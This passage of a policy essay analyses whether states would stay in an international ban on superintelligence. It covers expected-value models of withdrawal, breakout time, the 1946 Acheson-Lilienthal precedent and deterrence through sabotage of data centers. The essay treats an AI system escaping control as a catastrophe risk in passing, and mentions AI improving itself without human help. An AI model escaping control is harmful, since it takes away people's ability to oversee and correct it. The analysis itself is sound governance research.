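The following example is illustrative. Nobody knows the true values, and the numbers serve only to show what the choice depends on.

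Suppose a member of the ban values staying at 0, a controlled superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it leaves, it suffers penalties worth 10 and has a 0.5 chance of finishing. Let *q* be the chance that success turns into catastrophe because the finished system escapes control. Leaving is then worth

0.5 × [(1 − *q*) × 100 − 1,000*q*] − 10, which simplifies to 40 − 550*q*.

The state should leave if it believes that *q*, the chance of catastrophe, is below about 7.3 percent, even though the catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good. Leaving is worth 29 if *q* is 2 percent and −15 if it is 10 percent.

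Governments would estimate *q* differently, and the lowest estimate would matter most. Rendall and colleagues refer to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone, so that the least cautious decides for everybody. A ban might fail because one capable member disagreed that superintelligence was too dangerous, even if nearly all the other members were convinced.

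Now suppose the state has a rival with a 30 percent chance of finishing first if the state stays in the treaty. The state loses 100 if the rival finishes first and controls its system, and 1,000 if the rival finishes first and does not control it, so staying is now worth less than 0.

| Chance that success turns into catastrophe | Leaving | Staying, no rival | Staying, 30% chance that a rival finishes |
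|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +29 | 0 | −35.4 |
| 10% | −15 | 0 | −57 |
| 25% | −97.5 | 0 | −97.5 |
| 40% | −180 | 0 | −138 |

At 10 percent, staying is now worth −57, so leaving is the better option even though its expected value is still negative. The threshold rises from 7.3 to 25 percent. A cautious government may leave out of fear, even if it would never have left for the prize.

This assumes that leaving removes the rival's chance, perhaps because the state wins the race or frightens the rival into stopping. An exit could just as well end the ban and start the rival racing. At *q* = 10 percent, staying is better if the rival would have more than about a 44 percent chance of finishing after the state left and failed. A member that thinks its exit would prompt a strong competitor to race therefore has much less reason to leave than one that thinks the others would remain bound.

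Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result for a race that has already begun. An uncontrolled superintelligence harms every country, whoever builds it, so a state that waits gets no protection from its rival's mistakes. The harm therefore cancels out when the state compares waiting with going ahead. Tan calls the conditions under which competitors go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. In the example, too, leaving is better once the rival's chance of finishing passes 51 percent, however dangerous the technology is, though this is partly because an exit is assumed to remove that chance entirely.

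Tan's result suggests that restraint under a ban could collapse quickly once members believed that others had started racing. Small disasters might not stop the collapse, because in Tan's model the winner still takes everything after such a warning. The result does not show that a ban is impossible, since it assumes that the rival races, and a ban is meant to prevent that.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas imply that racing is then the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual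 race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the model's measure of technical uncertainty lowers those two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, so doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible makes a pause easier to sustain. However, pausing is more attractive in the model than under a real ban, because a state that pauses in the model can still win safely later, whereas a member of a ban gives up the prize while the ban lasts.

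### Warning time and the lesson of 1946

The premise that others cannot respond in time is about breakout time, a problem governments also faced at the start of the nuclear age. In January 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson took charge of a committee on the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed a panel led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared that March.

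The panel rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors. If countries owned plants that could make bomb material, a government that broke its promise would already have most of what it needed for a bomb, and neighbors would suspect even a government that had no plan to build one. The panel proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer activities to national governments. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, and its purpose would be obvious. The other countries would then have time to act and plants of their own to use.

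The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on who held the nuclear plants rather than on a promise to give notice of withdrawal. It never took effect. Bernard Baruch, who presented an American version at the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

Some writers on AI want a similar international monopoly on advanced research. Rendall and colleagues expect such proposals to meet some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. MIRI's draft agreement leaves monitored data centers under national control, which is close to the arrangement the 1946 panel thought inadequate. A member could break out by shutting out the inspectors, without having to seize anything.

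In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that countries would still know how to make weapons after complete disarmament, so a serious crisis could start a race to rearm. Whether disarmament was stable would depend on how much a head start was worth. If a few weeks' lead could decide a war, each side would watch the other's factories and be tempted to move first, but neither would gain much by starting if both could rearm at about the same speed and an early lead decided nothing.

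In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling imagined "a nervous world" in which a dozen countries have no nuclear weapons but have plans to rebuild them at short notice and to attack each other's facilities first.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument against an AI treaty. He writes that arms control in the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. He argues that an agreement to have none would be unstable, and that an AI treaty would be too if a lead of a few months would be decisive. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a case where limits reduced stability, but that example is weaker because Japan gained no head start by leaving.

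### Breakout time for AI

Breakout time depends first on whether the departing state still has its chips. At half speed, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 23 days.

That would be enough for a very capable model by the standards of 2026. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models his company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. But nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and a final training run comes after many smaller experiments. Three weeks is therefore how long it would take to repeat the scale of recent work, and a breakthrough could take much longer.

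Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would keep their monitored clusters, but a member that withdrew under the agreement's terms would first have to give them up, then obtain and house new chips. Finke cites construction times of four to twelve months, which give a rough idea of the delay, but those are for companies that build openly with a working supply chain. A state under sanctions would probably need longer, and the other members could see it building.

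Better algorithms shorten both routes. According to Kaplan, they account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although he still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The estimate behind MIRI's draft implies that efficiency triples each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. A training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁶-operation runs in a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one.

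The draft's limits on research would presumably slow progress, but stopping it altogether would be harder because work on algorithms needs far less equipment than a large training run. Scher and colleagues would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A notice period that gave enough warning when governments signed the treaty might therefore be too short ten years later, unless they kept lowering the limits.

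Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of how much computation Anthropic used had typically been too high. Intelligence agencies may do better than outside analysts, but to judge how close a departing state is to a breakthrough, other governments would need to know how efficiently it uses its chips as well as how many it has.

Schelling offers the best reply to the worry about time, which is that other members need not stop a departing state within weeks if its head start would not be decisive. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both keep large data centers as members. If either left, the other could resume work almost at once, which should discourage leaving to gain an advantage.

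The two countries would not start out equal, however, as Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether that matters depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do its own research. China would have time to catch up or steal what it needed if progress took years, but a seven-month lead could be decisive if it took months. Even if the balance held, it would do so because both sides could race, which the ban is supposed to prevent. Long breakout times make sudden exits harder, but they also give an advantage to whoever rebuilds first, which was the danger Schelling saw in complete disarmament.

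### Deterrence by sabotage

The usual penalties look too small to keep such a state in the treaty. In the worked example without a rival, a government that sees a 2 percent risk of catastrophe would leave unless the penalties exceeded 39, almost four times what the example assumes. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and safe from attack would worry even less about lost trade.

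Tan proposes that competitors agree in advance to share the gains, which would narrow the gap between winning and coming second. In Tan's model, a large enough share removes the suicide region, and so does making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Tan admits that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. An agreement between states to share the gains would also be hard to enforce, because a country with a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

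Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which would make a state's attempt at a breakthrough less likely to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Under their scheme, each major power would warn the others that it would disrupt any project close to giving one state dominance. It would start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, where states threaten to retaliate after an attack, they would threaten to wreck the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a treaty would hold without such a threat behind it.

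In the example, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and penalties of 10, a government expects to gain by leaving as long as its chance of finishing is above about 13 percent. To deter it, other states would have to be able to cut that chance from the assumed 50 percent to about 13 percent through sabotage, and the government would have to believe beforehand that they could.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report and try to answer several criticisms of the scheme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, argue that the threat may deter nobody, because a state loses as much by stopping its project as by having others destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This reply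 concedes part of the criticism, but sabotage may still delay a state that it fails to deter, and that delay would be useful for a ban.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that protecting data centers by building them underground takes three to five times as long, which favors the saboteur for now. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if states made their projects resistant to covert sabotage and hacking, rivals would be left with only missile strikes. Deterrence would then be dangerously unstable.

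The United States and China seem unlikely to bomb each other's data centers, since both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would go to war over activity that looks harmless from outside. They think war would be more likely if the rival's best systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, and note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether one state could gain a decisive advantage while the leading countries are only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states have less need to sabotage a rival and less reason to leave the ban.

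Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would last months to years, and that deterrence can work with vague lines, as it has against cyberattacks on the American power grid.

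A ban would help here because it sets earlier and clearer limits. An unreported training run, a cluster outside the monitored sites or a notice of withdrawal would each give other states some warning before any recursive self-improvement began. The threat of sabotage would in turn provide the penalty a ban otherwise lacks, which is why MIRI's draft permits attacks on forbidden projects.

Katzke and Futerman think so much force would be unnecessary, because leaders who understood the danger of war would not need a treaty to threaten them with it. This seems too optimistic, because it assumes that governments are rational and well informed, and a ban would have to restrain a government that misjudged the risk.

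### How a state would know that a breakthrough was near

Under a ban, it is not obvious how a government would come to think it was close to a breakthrough, as the pessimist's argument assumes. Companies now learn what larger models can do mainly by training them, and MIRI's draft would forbid both the large training runs and much of the research on algorithms. A government could extrapolate from small permitted experiments, but these might be a poor guide to abilities that nobody had yet produced.

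Strong evidence of a coming breakthrough would most likely come from secret work. The state would then already have broken the treaty, as North Korea and Russia broke theirs, and would have little reason to announce a withdrawal before finishing the work. The withdrawal clause would hardly matter, and the ban's success would depend on whether inspectors or spies found the programme.

A government might also have learned how to reach a breakthrough before the ban began. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. If governments agreed to stop only when companies had nearly automated it, the companies' staff would remember what had worked, and a member might reasonably think it needed only a few more months. If the ban began earlier, members would know less about how close they were.

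A state can leave without good evidence, however. The United States left the ABM Treaty to run tests that the treaty prohibited, without knowing whether the defenses would work. A state could likewise leave a superintelligence ban to find out whether a breakthrough was possible. In the worked example, a state that thought the risk of catastrophe was 2 percent would need only a 13 percent chance of finishing. Overconfident scientists could supply an estimate like that, and a self-judging clause would let the state withdraw even if the estimate was wrong.

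Other governments would be just as uncertain. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that calls to destroy forbidden data centers assume that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles or aircraft, and that tests of it are often wrong. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

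A member that was unsure of its own prospects would be less likely to leave, but uncertainty about its rivals could make it more likely to. In the example, a government that thought building superintelligence was a losing bet still left because it saw a 30 percent chance that somebody else would finish. A rumor, a defector's story or an unexplained purchase of chips could lead a government to such an estimate. Inspectors who could vouch only for the data centers they knew about could not disprove it.
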